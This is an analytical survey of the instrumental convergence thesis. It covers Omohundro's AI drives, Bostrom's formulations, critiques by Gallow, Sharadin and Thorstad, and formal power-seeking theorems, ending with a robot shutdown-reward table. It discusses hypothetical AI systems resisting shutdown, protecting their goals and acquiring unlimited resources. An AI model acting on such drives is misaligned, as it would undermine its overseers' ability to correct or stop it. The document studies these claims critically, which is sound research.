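# Instrumental convergence: do gains in capability serve almost all final goals?

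## The claim that intelligence serves almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful as means, including continued existence, knowledge, better technology, raw materials and more intelligence. An agent that wants to cure a disease needs laboratories and an understanding of biology, and one that wants to cover a desert with statues needs quarries and an understanding of stone. Either would get further if it could plan better. The idea mostly interests people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence, because it might let them predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

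The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His list includes self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play if it is switched off, and faster algorithms would improve its play in every future game, so even this harmless goal gives it a reason to resist being switched off and to rewrite its own software. More space, time, energy and matter would also help, and Omohundro said this was true "for almost all goals".

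In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the list of drives into a general thesis. Most later discussion starts from his wording, which varies in strength. He introduces the thesis by writing that some objectives are useful steps towards "almost any final goal". In the weaker formal statement that immediately follows, he calls certain things convergent in the sense that having them would make an agent more likely to realise its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which implies that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue them. A few pages later he returns to the stronger wording, writing that with mature technology, basic resources could serve "almost any goal".

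Later writers have adopted one version or the other. The philosopher David Thorstad collects several formulations in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Adam Bales and colleagues write of "a wide variety of final goals", while Richard Ngo and Bales, in a different paper, attribute "almost any final goal" to Bostrom. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also uses the strong wording. The critical account in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) drops the "almost" and applies the thesis to any goal.

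Intelligence could serve a wide range of goals without serving almost all of them. If a city has a million doors, a key that opens ten thousand of them opens a wide range of doors but fails on nearly all the doors in the city.

### Goals, and how an agent acts on them

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. For a commuter who wants to get home to her daughter, catching the train is an instrumental goal, and she loses interest in the train if someone offers her a lift.

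Bostrom pairs the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, computing decimals of pi, or making paperclips. He allows for odd cases, such as an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long, but he does not think they matter much. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of the thesis. On the strong reading, more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment; on the weak one, each pairing is possible in some environment. In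 *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

If orthogonality is true, "almost any" has to cover an enormous range of possible goals, most of them strange, but this implies nothing about how often each goal would occur. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow concedes that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives. He then sets this worry aside to see how well the instrumental convergence thesis holds up without it.

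To say precisely when something helps with a goal, philosophers and economists represent the goal by a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An act can usually lead to more than one outcome. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of those outcomes, with each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,u(o)$$

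Here $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $a$, and $u(o)$ is that outcome's utility. An expected-utility maximiser picks an act for which this sum is highest. Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), though it has rivals, some of which allow more risk aversion. Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that the theory doesn't specify what an agent should want. It constrains the choice of means and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes.

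Suppose an agent has a temperamental machine and a year to make paperclips, and its utility is the number of paperclips it has at the end. It can start at once, with an even chance of 100 paperclips and an even chance of 40. Or it can spend the first month studying the machine. That leaves less time for production, but it then has a 90 per cent chance of making 90 paperclips and a 10 per cent chance of making 30. The sums are:

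$$EU(\text{start}) = 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 40 = 70$$

$$EU(\text{study}) = 0.9 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 30 = 84$$

So the agent studies, though it does not care about knowledge. Given the same choice, an agent that values only the paperclips it finishes in the first month starts the machine straight away, because studying would leave it with no paperclips by then.

### How many goals is "almost any"?

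There are infinitely many possible utility functions, so counting cannot establish a claim about "most" of them. Such a claim requires a measure, a rule that assigns a size or probability to sets of utility functions.

Suppose a group of agents all rank outcome A lowest, at utility 0, and outcome B highest, at utility 1. They differ only in the utility $x$, between 0 and 1, that they give to a third outcome, C. Each agent's goal is then a point on a line segment of length 1, and the simplest measure of a set of goals is the length it covers.

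Suppose each agent can already take a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of B and a 20 per cent chance of A, which has an expected utility of 0.8 for all of them. A new technology that adds the option of C for certain helps only the agents for which $x$ is above 0.8. There are infinitely many of these, and their goals could fairly be called a range, but they fill only a fifth of the segment. If the gamble had offered just a 30 per cent chance of B, the technology would have helped every agent with $x$ above 0.3, which is 70 per cent of the segment. That is most goals, but it leaves out a large minority. If the agents had no gamble and could expect only A, the technology would help every agent except the one at $x = 0$, which likes C no better than A. Because a single point has no length, the technology would then help *almost all* goals in the mathematician's strict sense, meaning all except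 a set of measure zero.

The technology was the same throughout, but how well the agents could do without it changed. This is one reason to distrust any claim about "most goals" that leaves out the agents' situation.

The strict sense still permits exceptions, even infinitely many. There are infinitely many points in the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, yet their total length is zero. Length is also not the only possible measure. If engineers had some reason to build half of all agents with $x$ at exactly 0, a measure based on the agents people actually build would give that one point a weight of one half, and the technology would fail for half of them. The right measure for artificial agents is in dispute, and the choice can determine whether the exceptions are negligible.

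The same approach works for realistic cases, which involve more outcomes. Tarsney treats a goal as a list of utilities between 0 and 1, one for each possible outcome. The list is a point in a cube when there are three outcomes and in a higher-dimensional cube when there are more, so volume replaces length as the measure. He defines two grades of convergence. An instrumental goal is strictly convergent if an agent with a random utility function, facing a choice between two options, is more likely to take the one that serves that goal. It is absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. Gallow uses a weaker condition than either. An act on a menu of $n$ options counts as a convergent means if an agent with random desires has a better than $1/n$ chance of choosing it. With ten options, an 11 per cent chance would be enough.

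Bostrom does not say how to measure the proportion of goals that "almost any" refers to. He may have meant nothing more precise than the ordinary sense of the phrase, which might be nineteen in twenty. His examples would then have to show that the proportion is high, but a list of examples, however long and varied, supports "a wide range" much more directly than it supports a proportion.

### Having a thing and seeking it

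Bostrom's formal statement also infers what agents are likely to pursue from what would help them, and Gallow objects to this inference. He writes that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to secure it, and he might fail anyway. So one can accept that wealth would be useful for nearly everyone (convergent value) and still deny that nearly everyone will pursue it (convergent pursuit). To infer pursuit from value, one has to know what the pursuit would require, how likely it is to succeed and what else the agent could be doing.

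The paperclip agent with the one-month horizon is in Gallow's position. If it had understood the machine on the first morning, it could have made more paperclips that month. The knowledge is therefore valuable to the agent, but it will not give up the month to learn how the machine works.

Thorstad makes the same distinction with a different example. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An expected-utility maximiser would again weigh the losses against the gains, since its utility function covers everything it values, including its scruples, and it would reject the robbery because the losses are greater. The example does show how easy it is to overlook such losses when imagining an agent with a single simple aim.

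Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligent agent would pursue resources and self-improvement where a human would not bother, because the drawbacks would be small for it. He answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small has already assumed something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality forbids. This seems right in general, but some drawbacks do seem to shrink with ability whatever the goal. An agent that can learn to run its machine in a minute instead of a month loses less production, whether it makes paperclips or statues. Gallow's reply does show that we cannot assume every drawback shrinks in this way, because an agent might mind the lost minute itself, or mind changing at all.

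The case for convergent instrumental value is strongest for things that take no resources to acquire, and the standard example is information. Tarsney explains that an agent who gains information can still follow any plan it could have followed without it, by ignoring what it has learned. Such information can therefore add to an expected-utility maximiser's options but cannot remove any. Bostrom notes that this result rests on idealisations, including that the agent attaches no final value to knowledge or ignorance and that other agents cannot see into its mind. Even when these hold, information has no value to an agent if it would never change any of the agent's decisions.

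### Whose gain

The word "progress" is also ambiguous. It can mean a capability gain, which is an increase in an agent's own intelligence, knowledge, technology or resources, or it can mean an improvement in what the world at large can do. These differ because the agent may share the world with others who benefit more from the improvement. Bostrom's example is the Luddites, English handloom weavers who opposed the mechanised loom. The loom made textile production more efficient but threatened to make the weavers' skills worthless, so they may have had good instrumental reasons to fight it. He concludes that one can call better technology a convergent goal only after specifying whose values it is judged by and in what social setting.

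Even an improvement in an agent's own abilities may not help it if other agents react badly. According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a somewhat irrational machine would make more progress towards almost any final goal by becoming rational, provided that others did not treat it less favourably as a result. A chess robot that became good enough to frighten its owners, for example, might play fewer games. This problem does not arise for what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, because nobody else can react to its gains or use new technology against it. Most of his boldest statements about resources and technology concern agents in that position. An agent among equals cannot assume that it gains whenever the world does, but it need not assume that it loses either. As Gallow remarks, if power is the ability to pursue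 one's own ends, one agent can gain power without another losing it.

### The strong claim

In its strong form, the thesis is that for all final goals except a set of measure zero, a capability gain would raise the expected utility the agent can achieve. This claim about convergent value requires an actual improvement, so a goal for which the gain makes no difference counts against it. The corresponding claim about pursuit, which is harder to satisfy, is that for almost all final goals, an agent would choose to seek the gain given what it would actually have to give up to get it.

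Bostrom warns that even a machine whose only final goal was to calculate decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. If nearly every goal supplies such a reason, developers cannot make a powerful system safe just by giving it a goal that looks harmless. If a wide range of goals does, but not nearly all, the danger depends on which goals AI systems end up with and, as Thorstad insists, on how much else those systems would sacrifice for power.

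## The argument from examples, and the exceptions it admits

People usually argue for the thesis by taking unrelated goals, such as Bostrom's examples of calculating pi, making paperclips and counting grains of sand, and considering what would help achieve each one. The pi machine needs processors and electricity, the paperclip machine needs steel, and the sand counter needs a way to tell which grains it has already counted. But all three would do better with sharper reasoning, better tools, and more energy and matter. If such different goals benefit from the same means, it seems reasonable to expect that goals nobody has listed would too.

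Philosophers argued this way long before anyone applied the idea to machines. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), mentions John Rawls, who held that rational people would want certain "primary goods" whatever they think makes a life worth living. He also mentions Kant, who on one common reading derived a duty to help others from the fact that anyone with limited powers will sometimes need help. Both drew hopeful conclusions from convergence, whereas Bostrom draws an alarming one, because a machine with a strange goal might seek the same resources as people but have no use for people.

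### The case for more intelligence

Bostrom's argument for cognitive enhancement has two steps. Improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions, and better decisions make the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He concludes that enhancement should emerge as an instrumental goal "for many types of intelligent agent". Neither step specifies the goal, so the argument seems to apply widely. But the first step describes only a tendency. An agent gains nothing if its decisions were already as good as its goal requires, or if its situation never requires the abilities that were improved.

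Bostrom's own example of a useless improvement comes from betting. Suppose an agent thinks rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and no rain is also 60 per cent likely. It would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookie who sells it both tickets takes £1.20 and pays out £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers often use such "Dutch books" to show that beliefs ought to obey the rules of probability. Bostrom points out that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookies, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are and saves the effort of fixing them.

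He makes a much stronger claim about an agent that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Enhancement might give this agent a decisive advantage over everyone else, and so the power to shape the future of Earth-originating life and use all the cosmic resources within reach. A rational agent would therefore value enhancement very highly, "at least in this special case", provided its final goals are "fairly unbounded". A machine built to compute as many digits of pi as possible has such a goal, but one built to compute only the first thousand does not, since an ordinary laptop can produce them in a moment. The special case shows how much intelligence could help an agent with an open-ended goal, but it is little evidence of how many goals are open-ended.

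### Technology, resources and 32 paperclips

Bostrom takes better technology to mean, at its simplest, more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. A software agent could use faster algorithms, and an agent that has to build things could use engineering that needs less material and energy. The agent has to weigh these benefits against the time and resources needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has.

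The argument about resources depends on technology making them easy to acquire. Bostrom imagines von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. Once an agent can build a working probe, it can colonise much of the observable universe by launching just one, provided nobody is already there. When resources take so little effort to acquire, even those of marginal use are worth having. In his example, an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use matter from other star systems to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, or to build stronger defences around it. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent without such technology, and an agent that arrives late may find that competitors have taken everything.

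Even a modest final goal can give an agent reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom illustrates this in a footnote about an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, a round of tests might raise that to 99.99 per cent, and another to 99.999. The benefit shrinks each time but never reaches zero, so an expected-utility maximiser with nothing better to do would keep testing and keep acquiring resources for the tests.

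*Superintelligence*, Bostrom's later book, has a version with a million paperclips. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* quotes it and remarks that human beings don't behave like this "outside of insane asylums". One reason is that people want other things. Suppose the paperclip agent also has a faint preference for saving electricity, so that each round of tests subtracts 0.00001 on a scale where success is worth 1. The benefit of the first round is 0.0009, of the second 0.00009, and of the third 0.000009. The third benefit is smaller than the 0.00001 subtracted, so the agent stops after two rounds.

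In the footnote, the agent continues only if there is "no relevant cost" in doing so. The 32-paperclip agent is a good example of how a modest goal can supply some reason to acquire more. If convergent value requires only some improvement, however small, the example supports it. It is a much worse guide to convergent pursuit, because almost any competing reason would outweigh one this weak.

### Where more capability does not help

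Bostrom concedes many exceptions, which work in different ways. The simplest is that intelligence and knowledge take time and effort to acquire, and then take up storage and processing. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Once attached, the larva gets less from its brain than it spends maintaining it, though a brain could still be useful to it in other situations. This exception counts mainly against the claim that agents will pursue intelligence, because it doesn't show that intelligence would be useless if it required no resources.

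An agent that can rely on expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. The advice already improves its decisions, so becoming more intelligent might add nothing, even if it took no resources. But the advice has to be reliable, and an agent that can't tell good advisers from bad ones would still benefit from being able to. The exception is therefore most convincing when someone else has already made sure that the advisers are trustworthy.

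Bostrom allows that an agent may have final goals that involve being ignorant of certain facts. Making those facts easier to learn doesn't help the agent achieve such goals. For example, a person halfway through a detective novel doesn't want to know the ending, and greater intelligence only makes it harder not to guess.

Goals about the agent itself cause similar trouble. Olle Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) examines self-referential contradictions as one possible weakness in the orthogonality and convergence theses. If an agent's final goal is never to become more intelligent than it is today, any increase in intelligence defeats the goal. It is easy to construct similar goals about technology, resources or any other proposed convergent means. Häggström judges his challenges "far from conclusive", and a few contrived goals would do little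 to weaken a claim about a wide range of goals. They would matter to the strong claim only if such goals made up more than a negligible share of all final goals.

Other agents can also make ignorance or weakness an advantage. A bank clerk who doesn't know the vault's combination is safer because he is little use to a robber. Bostrom lists strategic commitments, signalling and other people's preferences among the reasons an agent may prefer to know less or be less intelligent. These reasons come from the agent's situation, so they can arise with almost any final goal.

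The same pressures can lead an agent to change its final goal. If possible partners don't trust it to keep its side of a bargain, it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström develop this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* for machines whose utility functions others can at least partly observe. Such a machine might rewrite its goals to bargain and promise more effectively, or to make threats and resist blackmail. They suggest that in highly competitive environments, machines might end up with nearly the same utility function, whatever they began with. If so, powerful agents may have only a narrow and unusual selection of the possible goals.

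The handloom weavers are the standard exception for technology. A singleton has no rivals to fear, but Bostrom gives reasons why it too might decline to develop a technology. It may foresee no use for it, or expect too little return for the resources required, particularly if it heavily discounts the future. Its final values may forbid the research, or it may have already committed not to do it. A world government that doubts its own stability might also avoid inventing anything that would help rebels or make its collapse more destructive.

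### More than what?

Sharadin makes a more basic objection: the argument relies on an idea of "promoting" a goal that nobody has defined precisely. He reconstructs the argument as follows. An agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes a superintelligent agent's goals, almost whatever they are. Therefore, almost any such agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources. Sharadin accepts the first premise and agrees that the conclusion follows from the two premises, but he disputes the premise about resources.

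On the most familiar account, an act promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it. This requires a baseline probability for comparison, and Sharadin shows that the obvious choices fail. Suppose the baseline is the probability if the agent does nothing. Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he leaves the committee alone. Doing nothing is then the way to get the job, but it can't raise the probability above that baseline, so on this account it doesn't promote his goal. Suppose instead that the baseline is the probability if the agent doesn't perform the act in question. Artie can now secure the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and if he doesn't write to one he will write to the other. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but it doesn't promote his goal on this account either, because he would otherwise have secured the job by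 writing to the dean.

A third possible baseline is the probability of achieving the goal just before the act. Artie, now employed, will most likely publish regularly, and his overall chance of a permanent post is about 91 per cent. Publishing only occasionally would give him a 75 per cent chance, so it counts against his goal on this baseline, even though it is far better than publishing nothing.

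Sharadin's remedy is to say that an act promotes a goal only in contrast with some other act. Writing to the dean rather than staying silent may promote Artie's goal, while writing to the dean rather than the head does not. Applied to resources, this gives two different claims about a goal $G$:

$$P(G \mid \text{extreme resources}) > P(G \mid \text{no resources})$$

$$P(G \mid \text{extreme resources}) > P(G \mid \text{moderate resources})$$

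Sharadin finds the upper inequality very plausible for almost any goal. This leaves a convergent reason to take a great deal rather than nothing, but that reason is dangerous only when the agent has no middle option. He suggests, not quite as a policy proposal, that guaranteeing agents a basic income could keep them out of that position. The lower inequality would be alarming if it held for almost any goal, but he thinks it plainly does not. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class would do worse with extreme wealth.

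The gum example and the 32 paperclips support opposite conclusions, and both seem a little overstated. A million dollars would help if the shop turned out to be shut, since the owner might open it for a thousand. So the money probably does raise the chance of getting the gum, and Bostrom is right that there is nearly always some use for a surplus. But the increase is tiny, and acquiring the million would take longer than "right now" allows. Sharadin himself thinks that convergent reasons to acquire extreme resources, if there are any, are likely to be very weak.

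On a rival account, an act promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal's content more closely. If an agent's goal is to count the sand on a beach, a world in which it has counted 99 per cent of the sand fits that goal better than one in which it has counted half. Sharadin concludes that this account can't support a dangerous convergent reason either. One difficulty is that an agent that has just built a power station has not yet counted any more sand, so the power station can only help through later acts.

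For capability gains in general, we compare an agent that has the gain with the same agent without it. Sharadin's argument shows that whether a gain helps depends on how capable the agent already is. Almost any agent that can do nothing would benefit from being able to do something. An agent that is already very capable benefits from more only if its goal still has room for improvement. There is always room when the goal has no ceiling, but soon very little when the goal can be finished.

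### Upgrades that change the goal

An agent that improves its own mind might end up with different goals. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has an instrumental reason to prevent this, because it is more likely to serve its present goal in future if it still has that goal. He calls this goal-content integrity. It complicates the case for enhancement, since an agent with a reason to rewrite itself also has a reason to do so carefully.

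Which reason wins depends on how much the agent has to gain. Let $q$ be the agent's present chance of achieving its goal and $q'$ its chance after an upgrade that leaves the goal intact. Let $p$ be the probability that the upgrade changes the goal, and suppose the changed agent would do nothing for the old one. The upgrade is worth the risk if

$$(1-p)\,q' > q, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < 1 - \frac{q}{q'}.$$

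An agent should accept an upgrade that raises its chance of success from 10 to 90 per cent if the risk of corruption is below about 89 per cent. If the upgrade would only raise its chance from 99 to 99.9 per cent, it should refuse when the risk is above about 0.9 per cent. Agents with modest goals are usually closer to the second case, so a small risk of corruption is enough to deter them. The 32-paperclip agent should therefore check its count without upgrading itself.

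The risk can arise without a programming error, because a more intelligent agent might find that its goal no longer makes sense. For example, a machine told to help souls into heaven might conclude that there are no souls. Häggström discusses a challenge of this sort from the physicist Max Tegmark, along with the possibility that moral realism is true and a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what it ought to want. Bostrom replies to the worry about morality that an agent could be superb at working out means to ends and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. This reply supports the claim that such an agent is possible, but it doesn't show that an agent considering an upgrade will turn out to be one, so the possibility of moral discovery still adds something to $p$.

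Häggström (2021) discusses a related objection by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They say the usual argument for existential risk from AI relies on general intelligence in one premise and on instrumental intelligence, the narrower ability to find ways to achieve goals, in the other. A machine with general intelligence might be able to question its goals as well as pursue them. But it would still need a reason to drop a goal, and an agent that judges by its present goal will rarely find one.

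Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality gives an agent any duty to protect its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she puts her brushes away. She isn't neglecting the means to any goal she still has, so on this view she is irrational on neither day. The argument implies that agents who abandoned their goals would break no rule of means-rationality, but it does not predict that they will abandon them.

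Critics answer that Marian is irrational on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses. Means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to a goal one has, so it makes no difference that she won't be disappointed later. Southan and colleagues hold that this rule covers means such as paint but not the goal itself, because giving up a goal never makes anyone fail at a goal they still have.

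For an expected-utility maximiser, the dispute comes down to which utility function scores the later days. Write $s_t$ for the state of the world on day $t$, $u_0$ for the agent's utility function when it decides, and $u_t$ for the one it will have on day $t$. The agent might maximise the expected value of either of these sums:

$$\sum_t u_0(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t u_t(s_t)$$

With the sum on the left, Marian presses the button, because an unpainted wall on the second day scores badly by the goal she has on the first. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument from this standard assumption, which is that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an act that it foresees would alter that function. The bargaining cases above show that "never" is too strong. With the sum on the right, the agent would do best to give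 itself a goal that the world already satisfies, if it could. It would then have little use for intelligence beyond what it needed to make the change.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument if agents choose as expected utility theory describes, using the utilities they have at the time. The timing problem is more serious if having a goal means only intending to bring something about, with no attitude to a future in which the agent has stopped intending it. Nothing guarantees that every intelligent agent will fit the theory. If an agent can drop a goal without being irrational, the case for enhancement also weakens, because enhancement takes effort now and brings its benefits later. An agent that will have dropped its goal by then can skip the effort and still be rational in the sense that Southan and colleagues defend.

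### What a list of examples can establish

The examples support the claim that intelligence is useful for a wide range of goals because they illustrate how better decisions lead to better results, which applies to any goal with room for improvement. We can tell that there are a great many such goals without inspecting each one. Even with the exceptions, intelligence appears useful to more than a few odd agents.

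The examples are much weaker evidence about the proportion of final goals that gains in capability serve, because people picked them. Bostrom's pi machine calculates digits indefinitely, and the goal of his paperclip machine is to make as many paperclips as possible. Both goals always leave more to do, and both are easy to describe, as examples have to be. A sample picked this way can overstate that proportion.

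Evidence from people has a similar weakness. *AI prediction case study 5* notes that Omohundro cites the human desire for self-improvement as evidence for his list of drives. But some people don't want to improve themselves in his sense. The Puritan John Cotton thought learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan, and many people without that fear turn down high-powered careers. If ambitious people count as evidence for the drive, these people should count against it, unless Omohundro's idea of self-improvement is too narrow. One could reply that they would find greater ability useful but are unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires. That would preserve the claim that capability is useful for almost all goals, but not the claim that almost all agents will pursue it. The reply also doesn't apply to Cotton, who would have refused greater ability even if it required no sacrifice.

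Critics also choose their examples, so the stick of gum and the wish to be middle class are no more a random sample of goals than the paperclips are. More examples are easy to produce on either side. Adding "and then do it again, as many times as possible" to any goal that can be finished makes it one that more resources would serve, and adding "without ever becoming more intelligent" to any goal makes it one that enhancement would defeat. Both methods can produce examples without limit, so we can't infer how common either kind of goal is from the number of examples.

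## Theorems that count reward functions

Researchers have proved several theorems by describing a simple environment exactly and working out what agents with every possible goal would do in it. These environments are far simpler than the real world, but the method doesn't require anyone to choose example goals.

### Using up a region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into a finite number of regions. Each region has a state, and at every step the agent chooses an action for each one. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and some actions are available only where it has put the right resources. An action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. A resource here is anything that opens up further actions, so a technology counts as one, and so does whatever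 the agent needs in order to reach a distant region. The agent's utility is a sum of separate utilities for the regions, and only the final state of each region matters:

$$U(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i(s_i)$$

Suppose one region is a city, another is a forest, and the agent cares only about the city, so the forest's term in the sum is the same whatever state the forest is in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it borrows and at some point yields more, as a solar panel eventually produces more energy than went into making it. They prove that if the agent can have a cheap lunch in the forest without disturbing its best plan for the city, then at least one of its best overall plans takes resources from the forest. This result is weak, because a plan that takes nothing from the forest might be equally good. But if resources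 from the forest would let the agent do better in the city than it could without them, then every best plan takes some.

They extend this to an agent that cares about the forest up to a limit. Let $\Delta u$ be the difference in utility between the forest's best and worst possible states. The agent will still take resources if they add more than $\Delta u$ to the city's utility. For example, if the agent would lose at most 5 units of utility by ruining the forest and gain 8 from the timber, all of its best plans disturb the forest.

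Their example is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits that can be 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may give some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to flip, it burns every bit in that region or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it burns or flips every 0 there, except possibly one. In both cases, it changes the region regardless of what anyone living there wanted.

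The theorems assume that the agent always finds a best plan, which requires it to know exactly what its actions will do. They also assume that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, and that a spare resource never does any harm. Much of the conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The agent also stands outside its environment, so self-improvement is awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a setting in which the agent can normally act only once every hundred turns but can act more often if it acquires certain resources. More computing power would then be useful whenever extra actions improve the final result.

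None of this shows how many goals meet the conditions. Under the volume measure, almost no agent is exactly indifferent to any region, so whether a goal meets them depends on how the gain compares with $\Delta u$ for that goal. But an agent with an ordinary goal, such as keeping one factory running, may well be indifferent to most of the universe.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results unsurprising. He argues that an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. He adds that designers could simply give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. This would help, but in the Bit Universe a large weight only makes the agent fill the region with 1s, which is good for people only if 1s stand for what they want. The designers would also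 have to get the content of the goal right.

### Markov decision processes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) count goals directly in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the present state and the action. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy picks an action in every state.

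Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function, which represents the agent's final goal. They assign rewards to states, so their count leaves out goals about the whole history of what the agent saw and did. Including those goals would change the count.

A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and as 8.1 when it is two steps away. The value of a policy $\pi$, starting from state $s$, is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

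$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

The optimal value, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, is the highest value that any policy achieves.

### Power as an average

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging the optimal value over a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, with two adjustments:

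$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't affect that reward. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, because the discounted weights of all future steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. An agent that can choose among $k$ states, and loses no reward in reaching them, has a power of $k/(k+1)$.

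An appendix adapts the measure to an agent that is still learning about its environment. In its example, the environment has five end states. At first the agent acts at random, and its power is 1/2. Once it has learned how to reach three of the end states, its power is 3/4. The other two are very hard to find, because only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to each. If the agent finds them, its power rises to 5/6.

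Both discoveries are capability gains that raise the average, but they help different shares of goals. The first helps every goal except those that rank the three end states equal, so it helps almost all goals in the strict sense. The second helps only the goals whose favourite end state is one of the two new ones. Each of the five end states is equally likely to be the favourite, so the second discovery helps two goals in five.

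Agents also won't necessarily pursue a state because its average value is high. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two-thirds, because the more powerful state is often a detour.

The measure also depends on the distribution. If every reward function in $\mathcal{D}$ rewarded only the shutdown state, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for a comparison that holds whatever the starting reward function.

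### Rearranging the rewards

Take a robot that can shut itself down, or can stay on and settle for good in a workshop or a library. Only the end state matters to it, and the three end states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible arrangements:

| Shutdown | Workshop | Library | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
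| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

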